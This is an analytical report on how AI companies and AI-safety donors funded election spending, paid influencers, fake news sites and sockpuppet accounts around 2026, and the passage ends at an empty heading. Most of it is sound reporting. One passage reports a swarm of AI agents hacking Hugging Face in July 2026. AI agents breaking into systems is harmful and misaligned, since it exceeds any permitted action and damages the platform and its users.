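Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its only large spending in a competitive race was about $5 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Some of that money came from Building the Future, a super PAC the network had formed to help candidates who favour data centres. Annie Andrews, who ran advertisements calling Graham "Data Center Darline", defeated her. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan.

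Other AI money did not fare much better. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, lists these results among others:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
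| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |

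Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters" on its scorecard. This is little evidence that voters punished candidates for their links to AI unless we know how many Republicans in close races were boosters. If 85% of them were, we would expect about 13 boosters among the 15 losers even if no voter had thought about AI. Republicans also did badly in general that night, and Marques lost in Alabama even though his AI money came from Public First, which supports stronger rules.

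### Advertisements about something else

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates and found that they often did not mention AI. If these networks wanted to change how the public feels about AI, one would expect their advertisements to talk about it.

Leading the Future funded two groups whose advertisements contradicted each other. In Utah, Think Big told voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas, American Mission praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". According to The Texas Tribune (2026), American Mission spent about $372,000 airing the Gober advertisement, whose closest reference to AI was a mention of technology investment to "defeat China".

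Public First did the same in Texas, where one of its super PACs promoted the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and another promoted the Democrat Colin Allred, again without mentioning AI. Each super PAC put its name on its own advertisements. But a viewer in Texas could not tell from the name "American Mission" that the group had anything to do with AI, and someone who looked it up would still need to trace the money one step further to find the donors.

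One exception was in Kansas, where Alliance for a Better Future supported an unsuccessful candidate with an advertisement that praised AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it.

### Opinion or fear?

An advertisement that never mentions AI can do little to change opinion about it, but it can still change how politicians behave. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said that a major purpose of the super PACs was to send a message to other candidates who might take a position on regulation.

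Leading the Future's accounts fit that explanation well. It spent $29.4 million supporting candidates and $8.2 million opposing one, Bores. A threat of this kind costs little because the super PAC rarely has to carry it out. The remaining $20 million would pay for only two more attacks of that size, but it could affect fifty votes if fifty undecided legislators each worry about being a target.

The spending on safe seats suggests that the super PAC also wants goodwill, since a candidate who was going to win anyway may still remember the help. Easy wins also improve the super PAC's record. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy and shows how it made the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, look better. Fairshake won all 74 of its safe races and 10 of its 18 competitive ones.

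The safety side has also thought about its effect on politicians. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave to candidates in both parties, told Curi that he stepped in because he thought a rich and ruthless opponent would scare politicians into silence. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers wanted to be able to say they had elected a champion of AI regulation. That would also have been a message to other candidates.

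It is unclear whether this spending still frightens politicians. Leading the Future's attacks made Bores much better known, and Graham's AI money gave her opponent an issue to campaign on. In a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had an AI super PAC's backing. Guardrails Alliance paid for the poll, and people often misjudge what would change their vote, so the true effect is probably smaller. But politicians who believe even part of the result have a reason to fear the industry's support as well as its opposition.

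The effort to change public opinion about AI goes mainly through the nonprofits, such as Build American AI, which runs issue advertisements and has a list of supporters. FEC filings show how much Leading the Future gave Build American AI, but the nonprofit's own total for 2026 may not be public until late 2027.

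## Investigations of hidden campaigns for AI industry positions

Journalists and campaigners have found some of what Build American AI paid for without waiting for its tax return. They read advertising archives, followed web links and searched a website's source code, and in one case an agency offered the money to a reporter. They have also found campaigns whose sponsors nobody has identified. The evidence linking campaigns to sponsors is much stronger in some cases than in others, but this difference is often missing from the headlines.

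### Bought supporters

Google and Meta publish approximate spending and view counts for political advertisements on their services. Transformer used these figures to estimate what Build American AI had paid for its list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates. By the beginning of March 2026, the advertisements that collected sign-ups had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 and received 10 to 12 million views. If nearly all the names came from these advertisements, about one view in twenty produced a name, and each name cost a little over a dollar, roughly twice what the broadband industry paid for each fake net neutrality comment in 2017.

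Build American AI ran the advertisements itself, so the dispute is over the word "grassroots", not the sponsor's identity. Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future, the super PAC that helps fund it, addressed Transformer's questions about the campaign. Leading the Future's leaders had recently told the news outlet Punchbowl that the list had close to a million names.

The advertisements asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home". One read "Congress must act now", which someone who wanted stricter rules could also have signed. Apart from the privacy policy, Transformer found only one mention of regulation on the group's website, in a template letter to legislators that read "let's clear away unnecessary regulations". A legislator therefore can't tell how many people on the list want Congress to override state laws.

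The number of people who sent that letter would be better evidence of commitment. If 1% of the 500,000 sent it, Congress received 5,000 letters, or about 11 for each House district. Brad Carson of the rival Public First Action called the list "vaporware". Transformer points out that Carson's group also uses spin, presenting itself as fighting "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

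### Paid voices

Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, was offered money to promote Build American AI's message about China. Lorenz turned it down and reported on the campaign for WIRED in May 2026. According to the passages that Obsolete quotes, an agency called SM4 was offering $5,000 a video on behalf of Build American AI. An SM4 staffer explained that the goal was to shift public debate subtly, so that Americans would see China's progress in AI as a threat to their safety and well-being.

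The agency wanted influencers who post about family and lifestyle and have "left-of-center" audiences, according to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter essay on the WIRED report. One script ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* lists jobs, data privacy and national security among the suggested subjects. The videos did not disclose the funding. People in the AI industry often accuse safety advocates of spreading fear, but here an industry group was paying to make people more afraid of Chinese AI.

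The link to Build American AI is strong because the agency's staff named it as the client, but the link to particular companies is much weaker. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) names OpenAI and Palantir in its headline, but the known donors are OpenAI's president and one of Palantir's founders, who gave their own money to the super PAC. When Lorenz asked Build American AI for comment, a Republican operative replied on its behalf.

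Web addresses in influencers' posts revealed a bigger operation. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (Philip Dowdell, Model Republic, November 2026) connects at least two dozen AI-related campaigns to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm. For more than a year, over 80 influencers on X shared links to articles that defended chip sales to China, attacked "AI doomers" or accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke". *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the influencers had a combined following of 14 million.

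Urban Legend pays influencers for each click or sign-up, so it has to track them, and Dowdell's method relies on that tracking. When a follower clicks an influencer's shortened link, the browser usually goes to an address at mycreator.studio and then almost instantly to the article. The mycreator.studio address contains a code for the influencer and the campaign. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with such links, most of them for campaigns unrelated to AI.

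Two facts tie mycreator.studio to Urban Legend. In 2022, WIRED identified another domain that the firm used, and links from that domain were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. Many of the links also lead to pages whose addresses list "urban_legend" as the source of the visit, and any address that lists another source also lists Urban Legend.

This is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns and fairly good evidence that the influencers earned money from them. Under terms and conditions from 2023, influencers earn fees for "conversions". One influencer, Kaya Jones, shared over a hundred of the links and also posted a referral link to Urban Legend with the words "Wanna be a paid influencer?" Dowdell writes only that the influencers were "likely" paid, which is fair, because a tracking link shows how the firm would calculate a payment but doesn't prove that anyone received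 it.

The clients are much harder to identify. One post described itself as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Some campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, which White House adviser David Sacks backs. Others helped Nvidia by praising the sale of its H200 chips to China or sharing an interview with Jensen Huang, who led the company until November 2026. But the White House also supported those sales, so an ally of the president, rather than Nvidia, might have paid for the praise. OpenAI is unlikely to have paid for the articles that call it woke. Three of the promoted articles even urged caution about AI, which suggests that the firm will work for almost anyone. Urban Legend declined to comment.

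Someone also seems to have paid for several of the articles. Trending Politics filed four of its five articles in these campaigns as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells "native editorial advertisements", ran an unsigned piece praising Nvidia's chip sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to the piece within two and a half hours. A reader who followed a paid recommendation to a paid article could have mistaken them for two independent opinions.

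The evidence is weaker in an earlier case. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, noticed suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale. The posts attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Someone may have paid all the influencers, but they could also have copied one another or used the same talking points.

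### What the law requires of a paid post

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, publishes guides on endorsements. Under them, people who recommend a product must clearly disclose a payment or other tie to the seller if the audience wouldn't expect it and it could affect how much they trust the recommendation. An influencer who takes $5,000 to praise a chatbot subscription therefore has to disclose the payment. But the FTC's authority covers deception in commerce, and it generally leaves political messages alone. The same influencer would probably not have to disclose being paid to say that America must beat China in AI, because that message doesn't sell a product.

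FEC rules don't fill the gap, although campaigns and super PACs must report their payments to influencers. In 2022, the FEC began requiring a "paid for by" notice on many political ads placed for a fee on another person's website or app, but it did not add a general requirement that influencers label paid posts. A nonprofit's video about China that mentions no candidate would usually fall outside these rules.

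California and Texas now require influencers to disclose payment for certain political posts, but these rules mainly cover candidates and ballot measures. TikTok bans paid political content, including posts that creators are paid to make, but it can't enforce the ban unless it learns who is paying whom.

An unlabelled post like those Lorenz described can therefore mislead its whole audience without clearly breaking a federal rule. Voters often have no official record to look up, so investigations are unusually important here.

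### Invented voices

In April 2026, a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode AI. Chen wanted a comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a news site called The Wire by Acutus and offered only a written exchange. Calvin sent a screenshot to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project. Johnston found no sign online that Acutus had a reporter of that name, and argued in Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that it almost certainly has no reporters at all.

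Acutus launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months, without naming any editors or writers. Johnston ran them all through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classified 69% of the articles as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and three articles as human-written.

AI-detection programs make mistakes, though probably not enough to explain the result. If people had written all 94 articles and Pangram wrongly flagged one human article in twenty, a far higher error rate than Johnston thinks it has, it would have flagged about five. It classified about 65 as fully AI-generated. A more serious worry is that errors can cluster. If the program misclassified one bland style of writing as AI-generated, it could be wrong about every article on a site that used that style.

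The site's source code is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the detector. The code that Acutus sends to every visitor's browser includes the form its operators use to create articles. The form has a field for background information "for the AI to use" and a button labelled "Generate Story Draft". Acutus also left its editing records public. On a typical article, 44 seconds passed between the first correction and the last, and someone pressed the publish button about 10 seconds later. The automated reviewer's overall verdict on 42 of the 94 articles was "needs_revision", but Acutus published them anyway.

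Acutus may still have quoted real people, since the form has a space for questions an "AI interviewer" should ask them. Calvin, for example, is a real person and could have replied.

The evidence about who paid for Acutus is weaker than the evidence about who wrote its articles. Johnston linked the site to Targeted Victory, the consulting firm whose founder helps to run Leading the Future. Transformer also found that Jill Barclay, the president of Build American AI, which is part of the same network, used to be a managing director at the firm. Such ties prove little on their own, because political consultants often move between organisations that agree with one another. Acutus also published articles on pharmacy reform, nuclear energy and franchising, so it probably had other clients.

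Leading the Future's reply did more to confirm the link than to refute it. In a post that Obsolete quotes, it said that it had not known about Acutus and didn't use it, but that an outside vendor apparently had, "without our knowledge". It said it had since stopped working with the vendor. The remaining question is what Leading the Future knew. The vendor may have deceived it, but a sponsor that doesn't ask about a contractor's methods can also truthfully say later that it didn't know about them. The companies behind the fake net neutrality comments escaped punishment on similar grounds.

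According to Obsolete, Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides. One was called "Doomers are dumb", and the other, "John Doomer", posed as a fanatical opponent of AI. "John Doomer" claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage the cooling of their data centres. Another post paired a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". Two weeks later someone attacked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. People associated with Leading the Future had blamed that attack on the same kind of inflammatory language.

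The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* reports that almost the only people spreading the accounts' content were OpenAI executive Jason Kwon and affiliates of Leading the Future, including its co-leader Josh Vlasto. This doesn't prove that they knew who was behind the accounts, since people tend to share their opponents' most extreme posts. The Tech Oversight Project describes the link more loosely than Obsolete does, tying the accounts to "people connected to" the super PAC. It would be bad if an employee ran a nasty joke account in the evenings, but much worse if the nonprofit paid for a fake extremist. Either way, anyone who took John Doomer seriously would have blamed real critics of AI for threats they hadn't made.

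Johnston also documented pornographic bots boosting posts from groups that Leading the Future backs. This is weak evidence about who paid for the bots, because anyone can buy bots to promote someone else's posts.

The largest set of fake personas defended Nvidia. In Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, from November 2026, Johnston identified more than 400 apparent sockpuppets. They had posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit over the previous year, mainly against limits on chip exports. Their profiles described day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. X listed about 80% of the accounts as American but warned for nearly all of those that the location might be wrong, which suggests they were connecting through another computer.

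The accounts' behaviour also showed that they were fake. When the *Financial Times* published a damaging report about Huang, six of them defended him with the same point about chip exports in nearly the same words. One account posted the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes. The network also supported the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war, and hundreds of ordinary Americans would be unlikely to care about both that group and Nvidia's export licences.

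The accounts targeted Chris McGuire most often. He is a former National Security Council official who argues for strict export controls. Dozens of the accounts together replied to him more than 100 times in a year, or about twice a week, which is a small campaign by the standards of social media.

Johnston traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. Even if that is right, it doesn't identify the client, and nobody has shown that Nvidia paid for the accounts. Nvidia had an obvious interest in the messages, but so did its shareholders and anyone hoping to resell its chips. An operator looking for work might also run a campaign for free to show a future client what it can do. Nvidia's spokesperson told The Midas Project that the company had recently become aware of the accounts and had tried and failed to find their source.

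### A coalition with one funder

OpenAI's own campaign in California did not use invented people. In 2025 the company lobbied against a state bill on children's use of chatbots that the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored. The governor vetoed the bill that October. The two organisations then prepared rival ballot measures. On 9 January 2026 they announced they would merge the measures, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

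Common Sense Media (2026) wrote the merged measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Chatbot companies would have had to use age checks to identify children and offer parental controls. The measure would have banned child-targeted advertising and chatbots that simulate romance with children. Independent auditors would have reported risks to the state's attorney general, who could have fined companies.

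Both partners were frank about what they hoped to gain. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told KQED that the company was drawn to Common Sense Media because voters, lawmakers and parents trust the group. Jim Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, was willing to take any route that would get the protections into law. The partnership fits Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" pattern, in which businesses and moral advocates support the same regulation for different reasons, except that these partners worked together openly.

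OpenAI was less open about the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, the group that recruited other organisations. Mysterium VPN, a privacy software company, summarises the *San Francisco Standard*'s investigation of the coalition. Three OpenAI lawyers had formed the political committee on 8 January, the day before the announcement. In February, emails to child-safety groups described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense" and put OpenAI's name in the small print. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the act.

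After Common Sense Media met opponents that month, the partners put the ballot measure on hold and turned to the legislature, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. In March the coalition asked groups to endorse a list of policy priorities, which the *Standard* called "vague but fairly uncontroversial". According to the *Standard*, OpenAI was funding the coalition entirely, but neither the coalition's homepage nor its membership page mentioned the company.

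At least two organisations left when they found out about OpenAI's role. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, declined to join after discovering it. An unnamed nonprofit leader told the *Standard* that the emails were "pretty misleading", but did not call them lies. The decisions to leave or not to join are the most direct evidence in any of the cases that hiding the sponsor made a difference, because people who had agreed with the message changed their minds about supporting it when they learned who had paid.

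OpenAI's role in the coalition was only partly secret. NBC Bay Area, a local television station, reported that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. A parent who saw the report would have known that OpenAI was involved, but would probably have thought it was joining someone else's group.

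Critics also objected to the measure itself. The privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a letter in March urging OpenAI to withdraw it, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. Common Sense Media emphasised that the attorney general could punish companies. That is compatible with EPIC's complaint, because a law can give the state more power to fine a company while leaving an injured family with less chance of compensation. A company facing several such lawsuits might prefer that. State senator Steve Padilla worried that the measure would put its rules into California's constitution, where legislators would have trouble revising them.

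Some other theories about OpenAI's motive are less convincing. Wilkins argues that the coalition would help the company appeal to federal regulators and avoid tougher state laws, but the coalition was promoting a state law. Gizmodo points out that Altman also heads a company that sells age verification. That could be a motive, but almost any major regulation will help some business owned by a rich technology executive.

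OpenAI didn't reply to Gizmodo. On 1 June, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that advocacy groups should "be honest about whom they represent" and avoid astroturfing, and promised to "keep making that case directly, transparently, and in our own name". The word "keep" is hard to accept, because OpenAI had funded a coalition whose website didn't name the company. OpenAI also said in the statement that it had made no donations to super PACs, and nothing about the California coalition contradicts that.

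### Applying the three tests

The cases fail the tests of sponsor, belief and support in different ways:

| Campaign | Does it disclose its sponsor? | Would the messengers say it unpaid? | Are its supporters real and committed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build American AI's list | Yes, but not all of the sponsor's donors | Probably, since nobody paid them to sign | Real; commitment unknown |
| Influencers recruited by SM4 | No | Unknown; an agency supplied the message | Real people, but the enthusiasm may be bought |
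| Urban Legend campaigns | Rarely | Some might | Real people with a reason to seek clicks |
| Acutus | No | The reporters don't exist | Reporters invented; some people quoted may be real |
| "John Doomer" | No | Almost certainly not | Invented |
| Accounts defending Nvidia | No | Unknown | Invented |
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | Only in small print | Yes, on child safety in general | Real; at least two left over the funding |

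The influencers are the hardest to judge, because nobody has published a comparison of their posts from before and during the campaigns. If an influencer who had never mentioned semiconductors suddenly expressed firm views on the H200 chip, someone else probably influenced those views.

Safety groups that pay creators should face the same tests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI catastrophe, launched a programme in 2025 to fund digital media and has since supported 30 projects, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month, enough for 20 videos at the price SM4 was offering. Some creators who have worked with the safety movement mostly post about other subjects, so their followers may not expect a funded message about AI. The institute is open about the programme, which is better than running it through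 an unnamed agency. But people who come across the videos won't have read the application form, so they need a label on the video as much as viewers of Build American AI's campaign do.

### Who is looking, and what they can count

The Midas Project, which is openly critical of OpenAI, investigated Acutus, Urban Legend and the Nvidia accounts, and worked with Lorenz on the investigation of the fake critics. Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which takes money from a foundation that also funds AI safety work. These interests are a reason for caution about phrases such as "OpenAI's super PAC", which Johnston's article on Acutus uses although OpenAI denies funding the super PAC. They matter less for evidence that other people can inspect, such as a redirect or a line of source code. Dowdell has put the data on Urban Legend online.

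The choice of targets is a bigger problem. Investigators who distrust the industry look mostly for its hidden campaigns, so those are what they find. If nobody investigates safety groups' contractors as persistently, a shortage of scandals on that side could reflect better behavior or less scrutiny, and the published cases aren't enough to tell which.

None of these investigations measured whether a campaign changed anyone's opinion. They counted followers, accounts, posts and advertising views. The 14 million followers of Urban Legend's influencers probably include many people who follow several of them, and most followers never see a given post. Urban Legend pays by the click, so it presumably knows how many people opened each article, but it wouldn't know how many of them already agreed with the article.

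## The "doomer" accusation: who funds warnings about AI

The AI industry's allies accuse its critics of manufacturing public opinion. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Americans' distrust of AI was not organic. According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of billionaires who had spent $1 billion spreading fear. By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking the same donors and their movement, effective altruism. Critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI, as Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

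### The accusation at its strongest

Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, a critical history of the movement, dates it to February 2012, when the Centre for Effective Altruism launched. It says the movement's founders marketed it through charities for the global poor. Some members later came to think that preventing a catastrophe such as human extinction should take priority over short-term causes.

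The accusation starts with the donors. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture, has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules for advanced AI or a halt to its development. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few people in or near effective altruism: the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, until his exchange collapsed in 2022. Coefficient Giving, the foundation that distributes Moskovitz's money, funds the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research. Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation, said AI safety infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

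The same donors also reach the public and officials by funding journalism fellowships, online videos and placements in Senate offices. A voter may then hear the same warning from a think tank, a reporter, a YouTuber and a senator's aide, and mistake them for four independent sources. If most people would not have worried without these efforts, their fear is manufactured, even if everyone who spread the warning was sincere.

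The claim about donors is largely right and the one about publicity is partly right, but neither shows that the public would have been calm without the money. To argue that it would have been, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The polling firm Ipsos had found nearly the same gap, 78% to 35%, in a survey published in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed and before Coefficient's largest AI grants. The later spending therefore can't have created the gap.

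### From $500 million to $43 billion

Critics of the safety movement have published very different totals for its funding, mainly because they count different things:

| Total | Who published it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million and $883 million | Two early summaries of public data | Funding for work on existential risk from AI, without the Future of Life Institute's $665 million |
| About $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion | Weiss-Blatt | The same two summaries with the institute's money added |
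| $2.879 billion | Weiss-Blatt, October 2026 | A later total for the movement |
| $5.9 billion | Bull Moose Project | Money already given, apparently to all causes |
| About $43 billion | Bull Moose Project | The $5.9 billion plus $37.8 billion in pledges |

Weiss-Blatt explained the first correction in a post preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*. Nearly all of the Future of Life Institute's $665 million came from one gift of cryptocurrency that Buterin made in 2021. Including the gift is reasonable in a list of who has money, but the gift is not a measure of spending. If the institute passes some of it on as grants, a total that includes both the gift and the grants counts that money twice.

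More than half of the $2.879 billion could come from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing people and organisations into the field) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and the foundation expected more than $1 billion in 2026. Together these come to at least $1.519 billion, or 53% of Weiss-Blatt's total if that total covers the same period and kinds of grant. About two-thirds of Coefficient's sum is the 2026 figure, which was partly a forecast.

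Even money that Coefficient has committed may not reach its recipients for years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI's progress, will get $68 million over three years. Counting the whole grant in 2026 would give a figure three times the average amount Epoch can spend from it each year.

*The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, counts much more broadly. About 86% of the money it counts is pledges, including promises by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their equity, which could go to any cause. The $5.9 billion already given includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient, which also funds a lot of work on global health and farm animals, so the total seems to include money for malaria prevention. The listed funders include Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who invests in AI companies and wrote a book arguing that AI will do a lot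 of good.

In a press release, the Bull Moose Project described the whole sum as spent "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". The *New York Post* used the figures to report that "doomers have been spending a fortune". The blog Pixel Envy criticised this as deceptive in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The same *Post* article quoted Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, complaining about the "huge ecosystem" behind AI doomerism. Build American AI had bought advertisements to recruit its "grassroots" supporters.

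The report's figures on party politics are more useful. It found that Moskovitz had given $135 million in political donations, all to Democrats. A spokesperson for the foundation had told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work". Both can be true, because a foundation's grants are separate from its main donor's campaign gifts. But a Republican legislator deciding how far to trust Coefficient's experts would reasonably want to know about the donations.

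### How much of it reaches the public

The largest grants Coefficient describes pay mostly for research, whereas manufacturing public fear would require funding work that reaches the public. Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that will work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, and it gave an initial $10 million to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute to encourage other mathematicians to work on AI safety. With Epoch's $68 million, these grants come to at least $308 million.

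The known budgets for public persuasion are much smaller. The Future of Life Institute said it might spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign, and it planned to spend $100,000 a month on digital creators, or $1.2 million a year. Another nonprofit close to the safety movement will spend $10 million on coverage of AI, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). These budgets total about $19 million, or $59 million with Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action. Even the larger total is under 6% of what Coefficient alone expected to commit in 2026. The list is surely incomplete, but the missing budgets would have to be very large for the movement to be spending as much on persuasion as on research.

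Research can also reach and frighten many people, even on a small budget. After a swarm of AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. A report on such an incident may alarm more people than a month of advertisements. But the hack would have happened without Redwood's donors, and OpenAI itself chose to ask for Redwood's help. If an accurate report on a real event frightened people, the donor who funded it did not invent the reason for their fear.

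Some of Coefficient's money may shape policy without going through public opinion. The Bull Moose Project reports that fellowships funded by the foundation have placed people in Senate offices, the Pentagon and the State Department. These placements could affect policy more than any advertisement, but they would be another form of inside lobbying and would not explain why voters are worried.

### "Protect What's Human"

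The Future of Life Institute's campaign began in February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) called it an "$8 million advertising blitz". The institute's own announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), said the institute "could spend up to $8 million", starting with a "six to seven figure" sum in each state. Initial spending across the five states could therefore be as low as $500,000. Reports that treat the $8 million maximum as money spent may considerably exaggerate the size of the campaign.

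In one advertisement, the institute asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents. In another, it praises the hands that built America and ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI". The institute is best known for warning about superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities, and in 2025 it organised a petition to prohibit the development of such AI. Viewers who support its campaign to protect children from chatbots may not realise that it also wants that ban. Still, the institute's advertisements are closer to its aims than those of the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake were, because they are about AI and call for regulation.

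A common reply to Sacks, included in Roytburg's article, is that the billionaires can't have caused the public's fears, because they worry about extinction while most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. That argument was good in November 2025 but became weaker three months later, when a safety group began paying for advertisements about work and children. Kollman found that interest groups do more outside lobbying when the public already agrees with them, so the safety group was probably following public opinion more than creating it, though advertisements can also deepen worries people already have.

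The campaign promised to "spotlight" the stories of ordinary Americans. Hardin does not explain how the institute would find these people, or whether it would pay them or edit what they said. Megan Garcia, the best-known speaker, had sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She had also testified before Congress before she took a prominent role in the campaign, so she clearly held her views already. The institute announced the campaign in its own name. On the available evidence, then, the campaign passes the tests of sponsor and belief, though it is as hard to judge whether its other supporters are committed as it was for Build American AI's list.

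### Creators and reporters

ControlAI, a London nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, works with people who already have an online audience. In 2025 the science channel SciShow released a video called "We've Lost Control of AI" and told viewers it had made the video with ControlAI, which is the kind of disclosure a sponsored video should make. The Seismic Foundation, which tries to make the public more concerned about AI's risks, also works with creators. Disclosure in one video doesn't show that others were disclosed, though, and nobody has published a full list of the videos that safety groups have paid for. Until someone does, people can fairly compare individual videos but not whole movements.

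Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist with a large YouTube channel, has described an offer that came with a script and an unnamed sponsor. If an agency won't tell a creator who the client is, the creator can't disclose the sponsor to the audience. The script suggests that the client wanted a trusted person to deliver its own words. Her account is good evidence that somebody is trying to buy opinion about AI without disclosure, but it would be wrong to count the offer against Coefficient or any other safety group without knowing who made it.

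Grants to journalists are harder to judge. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters and helps pay for their work at news organisations. It openly names Coefficient as its largest donor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The *Examiner* says that some of the fellows' headlines are favourable to AI, but that negative headlines attract more readers and often match the donors' concerns.

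A funder can influence coverage by paying for reporters, without editing any articles. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories about AI each month, five of them about harms. A grant pays for another reporter, who writes four more, three of them about harms. The number of harm stories rises by 60%, from five to eight a month, although their share of the coverage rises only from 50% to 57%. All of them may be accurate, but readers would still see more about AI's dangers because a donor thought the subject important. A note under each article disclosing the grant would help, although many people read only the headline.

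### Belief before money

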